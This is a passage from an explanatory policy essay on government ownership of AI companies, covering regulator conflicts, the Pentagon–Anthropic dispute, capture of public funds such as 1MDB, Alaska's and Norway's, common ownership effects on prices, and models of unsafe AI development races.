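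The Tennessee Valley Authority is closer to a government regulating itself, because both the power company and its environmental regulators were federal. Opponents sued under the Endangered Species Act to stop the TVA from completing the Tellico Dam, which threatened a small fish. The TVA lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1978, but Congress exempted the dam the next year. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had warned that large public enterprises and widespread regulation might be incompatible, partly because public agencies have friends in the legislature. A private company can also lobby for an exemption, but Congress had created the TVA and paid for the dam.

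Not every study has found a large problem. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that public and private American water systems complied about equally well, after accounting for other differences between them. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's detailed results do show several differences in compliance, which broadly agree with their own findings.

European telephone companies provide a more direct test of whether governments protect companies they own. In the late 1990s, new telephone companies had to pay the old national ones to connect calls to the old companies' customers, and regulators controlled the price. The economists Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied 15 European Union countries from 1997 to 2003 and found that new companies paid higher prices where the government owned more of the old company. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent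 of the government.

This supports the worry about favouritism between rivals and suggests a remedy, but the remedy may be harder to use in the United States since *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the President dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies. Congress could still write the safety criteria into law and require agencies to publish the reasons for their decisions, so that a company could challenge a decision that seemed to favour a publicly owned competitor.

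### Who pays for the harm?

Supporters of public ownership can reply that a government has to deal with the damage a company does. If a model causes a disaster, private shareholders can lose no more than their investment, but the government would have to pay for hospitals and emergency services, and would lose the taxes of people who could no longer work.

Suppose releasing a model would earn $10 billion before tax but cause $15 billion of harm to Americans, a third of which would fall on public budgets. Private owners would gain $7.9 billion after tax, so they would probably want to release it unless they expected to pay for the harm. A government with no shares would receive $2.1 billion in tax but pay $5 billion for the damage, so the $2.9 billion loss would give it a financial reason to stop the release.

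With a 5 percent stake, the government would still lose about $2.5 billion. With 50 percent, it would receive $6.05 billion in taxes and dividends and come out $1.05 billion ahead, even though the release made the country $5 billion worse off. The reply is right that governments have a reason to prevent harm, but they have that reason even without owning shares, and the income from a large enough stake can outweigh it.

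A smaller stake could improve some decisions. If officials looked only at the government's budget, they would make the right choice when the government's share of the profit equalled its share of the harm. If the government taxed profits at 21 percent and bore a third of the harm, it would need a stake of about 16 percent. Below that, officials would sometimes block models that did more good than harm, and above it they would sometimes allow models that did more harm than good. Nobody knows what share of AI's harm would fall on public budgets, so a government can't use this calculation to decide how much stock to hold. Deaths harm families far more than they harm the Treasury, and harm to foreigners may not appear in the American budget at all.

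The harm may also come too late to affect the decisions of the people in charge. A fund might pay dividends next spring from the profits of a model that causes an accident six years later, after the President and most of the fund's managers have left.

The reply works better for decisions inside the company. If the government replaced half of a company's private shareholders and held half the votes, the company's new directors would have more reason than the old ones to worry about hospital bills and unemployment. Public ownership could therefore make the company more careful but its regulator less so. A 5 percent stake without votes would not make the company more careful, but it would also have little effect on the regulator unless the government held a stake in only one company.

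### The government as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes officials regulating companies that their own operations depend on. A customer may want fewer restrictions than a regulator would. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest example.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. It later demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*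 (2026).

The Pentagon used a rarely invoked security law when it could have ended its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment explains. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that a government unhappy with the product could stop buying it, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. In a parallel case in California, the government's lawyers replied that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would a piece of equipment, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

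The courts have disagreed. In late August, the California judge ruled for Anthropic and blocked the blacklist. A week later, the Pentagon said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The Pentagon had separately designated the company under another law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to Krumins and Ligon's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

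A small public stake would probably not have protected Anthropic. Suppose the designation cost it $1 billion in profit before tax and an American rival got the business. A government that owned 5 percent of Anthropic and none of the rival would have lost $39.5 million, less than the Pentagon spends in half an hour.

A large voting stake might have helped the Pentagon instead. If the public's representatives had held half the seats on Anthropic's board and had followed the administration's wishes, they could have pressed the company to drop its two limits. They might also have stopped it from suing, since a tied vote would have blocked the lawsuit if it needed the board's approval. No judge would then have examined what the Pentagon did.

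The argument that governments bear the cost of harm doesn't help much here, because the government may want to buy surveillance. The Sanders bill reserves one seat on its commission for a privacy expert, but privacy isn't among the five goals the fund's directors must pursue. Those directors would answer to the commission, not the Pentagon, but the President, who commands the Pentagon, might also be able to fire the commissioners.

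## How have public funds been captured, and what has protected them?

Capturing a public body means steering it towards the interests of a group narrower than the public. A President who used the public's shares to win an argument with Anthropic would be capturing the fund. Others might try too. AI companies would like shareholders who leave them alone, and the fund's managers would like high pay and good jobs afterwards. Citizens might want bigger payments now, at the expense of people too young to vote.

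### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a small group with a lot at stake can usually beat a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose a decision by a public AI fund would give one company $1 billion of the fund's money. The company would readily spend $10 million on lobbying for it. Each of 342 million Americans would lose about $2.92, too little to justify the time it takes to write to a senator. Most people would leave the work to somebody else, as small shareholders with a vote do.

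George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to regulators in 1971. He argued that industries often obtain regulation that suits them, especially rules that keep out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

Under the theory, large groups can still win when each member has enough at stake to notice, as Alaska's voters did for many years.

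### Malaysia's missing billions

The Malaysian government set up a state investment fund called 1MDB in 2009. Najib Razak was prime minister and finance minister, so he ran the ministry that owned it. He also chaired its board of advisers, and 1MDB's constitution required his written approval for major investments and for changes of directors.

1MDB had little money of its own, so it borrowed. The American bank Goldman Sachs sold $6.5 billion of bonds for it in 2012 and 2013, and earned about $600 million in fees. US prosecutors later concluded that officials and their associates had stolen more than $4.5 billion between 2009 and 2015. The officials and associates sent some of it to shell companies with names very similar to those of real business partners. About $681 million reached Najib's personal bank accounts in 2013. He described it as a gift from a Saudi donor.

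The Malaysian officials who could have stopped this depended on Najib for their jobs. He replaced the attorney general in July 2015, while investigators were looking into the payments, and the new one cleared him six months later. Journalists and foreign prosecutors kept working on the case, and voters removed Najib's coalition in 2018. Malaysian courts have since convicted him in two trials, in 2020 and 2025.

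An American AI fund would be harder to steal from than 1MDB, which held borrowed cash that its managers could send abroad through private deals. Nobody could secretly transfer half of Nvidia's shares. The seven commissioners in the Sanders bill would also be a better safeguard than one prime minister. Favours that leave no money missing seem more likely than theft. A commissioner might give a party donor a seat on a company's board, or support a weak chief executive who is friendly to the White House.

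### What politicians do to investments

Political influence can cost a fund money even when it is legal. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) compared 2,662 investments by 29 funds, based on whether politicians were involved in managing the fund and whether it used outside managers.

| | Politicians involved | Outside managers involved |
|---|---|---|
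| Chance that an investment was in the fund's own country | 41 percentage points higher | 27 percentage points lower |
| Price of shares in the chosen industry, per dollar of annual profit | $4.15 higher | $4.56 lower |
| Change in that price over the next year | 4.2 percentage points worse | 2.3 percentage points better |

Funds with politicians involved tended to buy into industries where prices were already high relative to profits, and that ratio then fell. Their investments in listed companies returned 16 percent less over the six months after purchase.

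Bernstein and colleagues could not show that the politicians caused any of this. A government that wants a fund to develop local industry might put ministers on its board and also tell it to invest at home. The researchers also found no clear difference in how profitable the chosen industries later were.

American public pension funds provide better evidence about cause and effect. Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018), in *Political Representation and Governance*, studied the funds' private equity investments, which included property and stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange. An early version of the study covered 210 pension funds and more than 13,000 investments from 1990 to 2011, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Why Politics Has No Place on Pension Boards*.

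When a state official held one seat on a ten-person pension board in place of a member appointed from among the plan's workers and pensioners, the annual return on these investments was lower on average. It was 0.9 percentage points lower if another official had appointed the state official, and 0.5 points lower if the state official sat on the board automatically, as a state treasurer often does. For example, $100 million grows to about $259 million in ten years at 10 percent a year, but to about $239 million at 9.1 percent, which leaves the pension fund with $20 million less.

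Bad investments probably did not lead states to put more officials on the boards, because most states had fixed the membership decades earlier. Texas, for example, set the make-up of its teachers' pension board in 1974, before private equity was an important investment. The link between officials on boards and bad investments also held among pension funds within the same state.

The officials had relatively strong financial education and experience, so ignorance doesn't explain their poor results. In a draft of the same paper, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2016) found that boards with more officials favoured investment funds based in their own state and managers with shorter track records. Results were also worse where officials had received more campaign money from the finance industry.

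Members elected by workers and pensioners also did somewhat worse than appointed ones, by 0.2 to 0.4 points for each tenth of the board they made up, mostly because they had less financial experience. A fund that put ordinary citizens on its board might have the same problem, but training or expert advice could reduce it.

The Sanders commission would have fewer chances to pick bad investments, because the law would decide which companies handed over shares. But the commission would still choose directors, cast votes and perhaps decide which shares to sell. Researchers would find it much harder to tell whether a commissioner had backed the wrong director as a favour than to measure a low return.

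### Paying for access

Companies that want a public fund's money sometimes bribe the officials who control it. Paul Silvester, Connecticut's treasurer in the late 1990s and a former investment banker with an MBA, took bribes to place state pension money with particular private equity funds. Andonov and colleagues recount that the pension fund put $27.5 million into one of these, Keystone Venture V, in 1998 and got back only 8 cents for each dollar.

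A fund's own managers can also sell access to it. Fred Buenrostro, the chief executive of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, took $200,000 in cash from a former board member. Private equity firms were paying that former board member to win the fund's business. Buenrostro went to work for the man's company after leaving CalPERS in 2008, and in 2016 a judge sentenced Buenrostro to four and a half years in prison.

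These cases complicate the finding that funds with outside managers invested better. Outside managers may keep politicians away from individual decisions, but they have a reason to court whoever awards their contracts. In 2010 federal regulators adopted a rule to discourage this. If an investment firm gives more than a small sum to an official who can influence a public pension fund's choice of managers, it can't collect fees from that fund for two years. Most of the investments in the pension study came before the rule, so political donations may do less damage now.

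The rule wouldn't help much with an AI fund, because AI companies would want the fund's votes rather than management fees. A better rule would ban the fund's representatives on company boards from later working for those companies. The Sanders bill already has such a ban for commissioners, and Congress could extend it to the directors they choose.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaskans amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties in a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings, but the constitution bars it from spending the principal, the money originally saved. The fund held more than $91.2 billion at the end of May 2026, according to UAO's *The State Buys In* (2026).

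The state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and for more than 30 years a formula based on the fund's earnings set the amount. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed spending some of the earnings on government. The dividend was large enough for every family to notice, unlike the $2.92 in the earlier example.

Then oil prices collapsed and the state ran short of money. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the formula didn't oblige the legislature to pay. A law passed in 2018 limits the state's annual withdrawals to about 5 percent of the fund's average value. Dividends and public services share that money, and politicians argue over the split every spring.

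Mike Dunleavy was elected governor of Alaska in 2018 after promising full dividends. The next year he vetoed $130 million of state funding for the University of Alaska. In 2022, when oil prices were high and Dunleavy was running for re-election, the state senate voted for payments of about $5,500. The final payment was $3,284, including $662 to help with energy costs, and the money began to arrive seven weeks before the election.

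By 2025 the payment was only $1,000, so a family of four got $4,000, down from $13,136 three years earlier. The old formula would have given each person nearly $4,000, at a total cost of around $2.5 billion. Legislators chose to spend more on schools and overrode Dunleavy's vetoes to do it.

It's hard to say who was capturing Alaska's fund. Large dividends favour today's residents over future ones, who can't vote yet, while small dividends favour the rich, because the state has no income tax. Cutting everyone's payment by $1,000 takes 5 percent of a $20,000 income but only 0.5 percent of a $200,000 income. The money saved also lets the state avoid taxing the higher earner.

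The constitutional protection of the principal has held throughout these fights, but the dividend formula, set only by ordinary law, failed when money was tight. A federal AI fund would also rest on ordinary law unless the U.S. Constitution were amended, which requires the approval of 38 states. Without an amendment, Congress could vote to spend the fund at any time.

UAO, whose audience is large investors, points out that a dividend gives households a reason to defend a fund. This helps protect the fund from politicians who want to raid it. But the same payments could turn voters against safety rules that reduce AI companies' profits.

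### How Norway divides the job

Norway's oil fund is the usual example of a well-run public fund, but the country handled its first oil money badly. Bernstein and colleagues recount that in the 1970s and 1980s the government spent most of the money at once. Some of it paid for roads and universities, but some subsidised dying industries such as shipbuilding, and much of the money for new businesses went to friends or relatives of politicians and officials. Oil revenue then fell from about $11.2 billion in 1985 to $2.4 billion in 1988, and many banks failed. Norway created its fund in 1990 and first put money into it in 1996.

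The fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, was worth 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025. That is more than $390,000 for each Norwegian, according to Prospect. The Norwegian government describes three main roles:

- **Parliament** endorses the most important decisions, such as keeping 70 percent of the fund in shares.
- **The Ministry of Finance** sets the investment strategy, including a benchmark index of thousands of companies and bonds.
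- **Norges Bank**, the central bank, buys the investments and votes the shares without taking instructions from the ministry on individual companies.

Norges Bank has to keep the portfolio close to the index. This makes it hard for a minister to steer money to a friend's company or for the bank's managers to make large bets. About 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the index, so the managers' choices account for very little of it. The ministry publishes a comparison of the fund with its index, so anybody could see that the fund earned 0.28 percentage points less in 2025.

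A spending rule limits how much politicians can take. Over time, the government is supposed to withdraw no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it estimates at 3 percent a year. On the fund's value at the end of 2025, that would be about 638 billion kroner. In a normal year the government should withdraw well below this, so that it can take more in a recession.

The rule is a political guideline that a majority in parliament could abandon, and it has survived because the large parties support it. The money goes into the state budget and pays for public services, so there are no individual payments for Norwegians to fight over. But they have come to depend on the fund, which was expected to pay for about 27 percent of the central government's budget in 2026. An expert report for the Norwegian government warned that returns might fall just as the pressure to withdraw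 more money rose.

Two other limits keep politicians from using the fund to control individual companies. The fund can't invest in Norwegian companies, so a minister can't use it to rescue a shipyard before an election. (A separate fund, about 2 percent as large, invests in Norway and its neighbours.) It also can't own more than 10 percent of the voting shares in a listed company, and usually owns far less. These small stakes limit both the harm it can do and its influence. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that the fund opposed Elon Musk's $1 trillion pay package at Tesla in November 2025, but Musk got the package anyway.

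Norway also tries to avoid profiting from serious wrongdoing. Under the rules in force until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies for things like forced labour, severe pollution or making nuclear weapons. It could recommend excluding a company or putting it under observation, but Norges Bank made the decision. Both the advice and the decision became public.

By the end of 2025, the fund had excluded 115 companies on the council's advice, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*. The bank usually followed the council. *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that over that period the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's recommendation and put seven others under observation that the council had wanted to exclude.

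### What parliament decided in November 2025

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers the Israeli military had used in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department objected. In October, Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg told parliament that the ethics rules needed a review.

Parliament agreed on 4 November. Of its 169 members, 85 voted for the change and 17 against, Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reported. The resolution, which the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025) quotes in full, asked the government to:

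- keep the fund broadly diversified and aim for the highest return at an acceptable risk
- review the ethics rules
- stop the council from recommending exclusion or observation, and the bank from ordering either, until new rules were ready
- react faster when a war or similar event changed conditions in a country
- make sure the fund's investments didn't break Norway's obligations under international law

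The bank could no longer formally exclude a company on ethical grounds, and the council's new warnings became secret. But the list of unacceptable products and conduct stayed the same, and companies already excluded stayed out. The council could still investigate companies and tell the bank what it found. The bank could still question a company, vote against its board or sell its shares as part of ordinary management. The change was reported in some headlines as a suspension of Norway's ethics rules, which was a slight overstatement.

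The main reason Stoltenberg gave for suspending the fund's ethics rules was its large technology holdings. The council had been investigating several technology companies, and a UN expert had criticised Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet for supplying cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. According to IPE, Stoltenberg said a fund that couldn't hold the world's largest companies could hardly remain a global index fund. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) reported that the seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15 percent of the fund's shareholdings. Stoltenberg feared that the Caterpillar decision would become a "template" for selling technology shares worth up to $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

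If Norway's fund had sold its $230 billion of technology shares, it would have received cash and bought other assets, so its only loss would have been any extra return it missed. If the technology shares then beat their replacements by 5 percentage points a year, the fund would miss $11.5 billion annually, or about $2,000 per Norwegian. If they did worse, the fund would gain from the sale.

It isn't clear that a sale was likely. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said the decision "had no root in reality" because the technology shares weren't at risk, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). The bank could also have rejected any advice to sell, but it had followed the council's advice in most cases, so Stoltenberg's fear had some basis.

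American pressure may also have mattered. Stoltenberg acknowledged that Washington had expressed its concerns about Caterpillar, and Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left party, accused the government of accommodating Trump and "tech oligarchs". The public evidence doesn't show how much this pressure mattered, or that the companies asked for the change. They may not have needed to ask, because the fund owned so much of their stock that protecting its returns required letting it keep the shares.

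Whether this counts as capture depends on whose interests the change served. Parliament voted openly and had a legitimate reason to worry about pensions and hospitals. But the Greens' leader, Arild Hermstad, had a point when he told the newspaper that a big enough company could now do whatever it wanted, since the fund has no comparable reason to rewrite its rules for a small mining company.

In a report delivered on 15 October 2026, a government-appointed committee proposed that the council keep assessing companies but stop recommending what to do about them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The bank would normally try to change a company's behaviour before excluding it. It would still publish the names of excluded companies and the reasons, but the council's advice would stay private (Tollersrud, *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*,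 2026). Norwegians might therefore never hear about a company that the council considered unacceptable but the bank decided to keep.

*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that the government planned to consult the public before making its own proposal. The committee's report therefore didn't itself change the rules.

### What an AI fund could copy

Some of the protections for Norway's fund would work for almost any fund, while others depend on holding small stakes in many foreign companies. The table compares Norway's fund with one that holds half of every large American AI company.

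| Protection | In Norway | In a US AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | About 3 percent a year over time | Easy to adopt, but Congress could repeal it |
| Managers separate from ministers | The central bank invests and votes | Possible, but the President might be able to fire the managers |
| Close tracking of an index | Leaves little room to favour a company | Could limit favouritism in buying and selling, but not in voting |
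| No domestic companies | Ministers can't use the fund to save local jobs | Impossible, because the fund exists to own domestic companies |
| Cap on each stake | 10 percent of a company's votes | Impossible at 50 percent, but easy for a 5 percent gift |
| Ethical exclusions | The fund can sell and invest elsewhere | Selling would defeat the purpose of the fund |

Publishing information is one of the easier protections to copy. Norway's fund announces its votes before shareholder meetings, which gives critics time to object. An American fund could do the same and publish every request it received from a politician or a company. This wouldn't prevent a private phone call, but an official who hid one would break a clear rule.

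The most serious gap is the lack of a ban on investing in domestic companies. Norwegian ministers have little to gain from choosing a director at a Japanese carmaker, but an American senator might care a lot about where an AI company builds its next data centre. If the fund held half the company, the senator could press the commission to have it built in the senator's own state. The pension boards with more state officials similarly favoured local investments.

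The Norwegian state's 67 percent stake in Equinor, the country's largest oil company, is closer to the Sanders plan than Norway's oil fund is. A government ministry manages that stake. Norway designed the fund, by contrast, to turn income from one risky domestic industry into small stakes in thousands of foreign companies.

An AI fund could move in the same direction by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a world index. That would make it less dependent on AI profits and less useful to a President who wanted to control the companies. If the fund began with a gift of 5 percent of OpenAI, which would be about one-fiftieth the size of Norway's fund, the switch might take only a few years once the shares were listed.

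A $7 trillion fund would take much longer. After ten years of selling 5 percent of its holdings a year, its stakes would still be about three times Norway's limit. Its commissioners would have the most power in the early years, before the fund had built any of the broad political support that has protected Norway's fund.

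## What changes when one fund owns part of every competitor?

A public fund that owns part of every AI company could do harm even if it resisted all pressure from politicians and lobbyists, because it may not want those companies to compete. When one investor holds shares in several competing companies, economists call it common ownership.

Suppose Lantern, the invented tutoring company, has one rival, Beacon. If Lantern cuts its price, it sells enough extra lessons to earn $20 more. Beacon loses $50, because some of its customers leave and it has to charge the others less. Ana, who owns shares only in Lantern, wants the price cut. A fund that owns half of each company would gain $10 from Lantern and lose $25 from Beacon, so it would prefer Lantern to keep its price the same. Parents would then pay more for lessons than if Lantern had cut its price.

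### The weight on a rival's profit

Lantern's manager has to answer to both owners. In a theory that the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published in 2000, the manager considers what each owner earns from all their shares, and pays more attention to owners with more control. As Kennedy, O’Brien and colleagues explain in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017), this is the same as maximising Lantern's profit plus a fraction of Beacon's. That fraction is

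weight = sum of (control of Lantern × stake in Beacon) ÷ sum of (control of Lantern × stake in Lantern)

where each sum covers all of Lantern's owners. Suppose each owner's control equals their stake, Ana owns whatever part of Lantern the fund doesn't, and somebody else owns the rest of Beacon.

| | Fund owns 50% of both | Fund owns 5% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Fund: control of Lantern × stake in Beacon | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |
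| Ana: control of Lantern × stake in Beacon | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.95 × 0 = 0 |
| Fund: control of Lantern × stake in Lantern | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |
| Ana: control of Lantern × stake in Lantern | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 |
| Weight on Beacon's profit | 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.0025 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 0.003 |

With a weight of 0.5, the manager counts Beacon's $50 loss as $25, which is more than Lantern's $20 gain, so the manager leaves the price unchanged. With a weight of 0.003, the manager counts the loss as about 14 cents and cuts the price. The smaller stake is a tenth the size of the larger one, but its weight is about 1/180 as large, because the fund has less money in Beacon and less control over Lantern.

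The weight also depends on who owns the rest of the shares. If 95 people each owned 1 percent of Lantern, a fund with 5 percent would be by far the largest owner, and the weight would rise to about 0.21. Most frontier companies have founders or trustees with a lot of control, so the example with Ana probably fits them better. If the fund's shares carried no votes and gave it no other influence, the weight would be zero.

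Some AI companies already own part of a rival. Google owns about 13.4 percent of Anthropic, so when Anthropic earns an extra dollar by winning a customer from Google, about 13 cents of it belongs to Google. Google's managers therefore have a financial reason to give Anthropic's profit a weight of about 0.13, nearly fifty times the weight from the 5 percent fund.

### The dispute over air fares

Economists have argued for years about whether common ownership raises prices. Much of the argument is about U.S. airlines, which share many of their largest shareholders. At the end of 2016, the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines owned nearly half of it, and all seven were also among Southwest's ten largest.

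*Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) used a 10 percent sample of US airline tickets from 2001 to 2014. It treated each route as a separate market and measured its concentration. The usual measure adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so two airlines with equal shares score 50² + 50² = 5,000. Common ownership adds points for each pair of rivals, based on their market shares and the weights in the formula. One fund owning half of both airlines would add 2,500 points, while one owning 5 percent of both would add about 14.

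Common ownership added about 2,500 points to the index of market concentration for the average airline route in 2014. Under US merger guidelines at the time, a merger that added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market was presumed likely to harm competition.

Azar and colleagues then compared changes in common ownership on each route with changes in fares, allowing for differences such as distance and the number of non-stop airlines. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership, or roughly $6 to $14 of a $219 ticket. They made a second estimate using BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a competing fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a tiny part of that deal, so expected changes in air fares are unlikely to have caused it. The deal increased common ownership more on some routes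 than on others, and from those differences they estimated that common ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 percent. The published version of the study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), kept the main conclusion.

Kennedy and colleagues objected that the measure includes market shares, which can change for the same reasons as fares, so they used the ownership weights instead. To isolate changes in ownership that had nothing to do with the airline business, they used the BlackRock deal and airlines' membership of a stock-market index, which affects how many of their shares index funds buy. They found either no relationship between common ownership and fares or a negative one. Estimates from their model of how airlines set fares were also consistent with common owners having no influence on managers. The investment-fund industry's trade association paid for the research but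 had no input into the analysis.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tested the measure by replacing parts of it with false data. The relationship with fares remained when they used real market shares and false ownership, but disappeared when they used real ownership and false market shares. They concluded that market shares, not ownership, had produced the original result.

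Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022) replied with *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”*, which found a flaw in that test. Suppose two airlines each carry half the passengers on a route, and one leaves. The test gave the departed airline a share of zero but left the other at 50 percent, even though it now carried everybody. The measure should have changed only with ownership, but it also changed whenever an airline entered or left. After correcting this, Azar and colleagues again found higher fares where common ownership had increased, and the effect was larger than in their first study.

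The reply seems right about the test, but it leaves open how much control these shareholders had. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy protection during half the period, when its shareholders may have had little control. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when they assumed that a bankrupt airline's shareholders lost either their control or their claim on its profits. The evidence that small stakes raise prices is therefore mixed.

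Resolving this dispute matters much less for the Sanders fund. The dispute is largely about whether an investor with 5 or 10 percent of an airline can influence its fares, whereas Sanders's commission could choose about half the directors of every large AI company. Azar and colleagues considered it an obvious problem if one owner had more than half the votes throughout an industry, but the Sanders fund would have exactly half.

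### Would a public fund want high prices?

Common ownership reduces competition only if the fund also wants less of it. A private investor usually does, because higher profits make the investor richer, but a public fund belongs to citizens, who are also customers. If the public owns half of an AI company's stock and the company overcharges an American customer by a dollar, the public gets back about 60 cents in tax and dividends, and private shareholders get the rest. A commission that cared about citizens' total income would oppose the overcharge.

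It might favor higher prices for foreign customers, since Americans would get the 60 cents without paying the dollar. Politicians might also prefer high prices at home, because voters would see a larger annual payment but might not notice that a bank had passed on the cost of its AI. The bill makes fair competition one of the commission's goals, which should restrain it. But as Azar and colleagues point out, common owners don't have to ask for higher prices, because managers may compete less when nobody presses them to compete harder.

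A broader fund that also owned the banks and hospitals that buy AI would have less reason to accept high AI prices, because its losses on those buyers would offset some of its gains from AI companies. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found a similar pattern in airline data. Fares rose with common ownership among airlines but fell with common ownership between airlines and other industries. Ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares. This supports OpenAI's idea of a fund that invests across the economy over one that holds only AI stock, although a correlation in one industry is limited evidence.

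Higher prices are only one possible result. *Characteristics Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that the effect of common ownership is uncertain when companies can change their products. Lantern could concentrate on mathematics and Beacon on languages, so that they took fewer customers from each other. Some pupils might get better lessons, but each company would have less competition in its own subject.

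### Slowing a dangerous race

Less competition might be good if competition makes AI companies careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, because precautions slow a team down.
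4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly has a better chance of winning, but its AI is more dangerous if it does win. The gain is larger when the team hates losing. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two effects balance when

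*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

with a maximum of 1. Lower enmity therefore makes every team more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Shared ownership could also reduce it. If a manager gives a rival's profit a weight of 0.5, the rival's success is worth half as much to the manager as the company's own, so enmity (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams and *μ* = 1.

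| What the teams know | No shared owner | Fund owns 5% of both | Fund owns 50% of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Only their own | 66.7% | 66.6% | 55.6% |
| Everybody's | 66.7% | 66.6% | 41.7% |

A 5 percent stake barely changes the race, just as it barely changed Lantern's price. A 50 percent stake reduces the danger in every row, though the figures depend heavily on *μ*. If *μ* were 0.5, so that cutting corners mattered more relative to ability, the danger in the first row would fall from 75 percent with no shared owner to 50 percent with the large fund, instead of from 50 percent to zero.

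Real AI companies don't fit the model very well. They release new models every few months, several make money at once, and the leader often changes. They can also adjust their precautions as they learn, whereas the model's teams choose once. Some precautions make a product more reliable and help it sell. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster affects all the companies equally. In practice, a bad accident might ruin the company responsible and help its competitors, which would make each company more careful.

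AI companies also compete for reasons other than money. A public shareholding wouldn't stop a founder from wanting to be first, or from thinking that a rival would misuse the technology. And if a Chinese company outside the fund were close behind, American companies would still have a reason to race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants responded to what their opponent had done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices. This supports the idea that competition itself can make people less careful, but a simple game can't show how a company's board would behave.

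In newer models, companies respond to each other over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies improve their technology until they decide to stop, and further progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. They never stop earlier than a monopolist would. A monopolist keeps going until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk to its own future income, so it too ignores the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Reducing competition therefore wouldn't make a profit-seeking owner careful enough, and a public owner would have to consider that wider harm as well as its profits.

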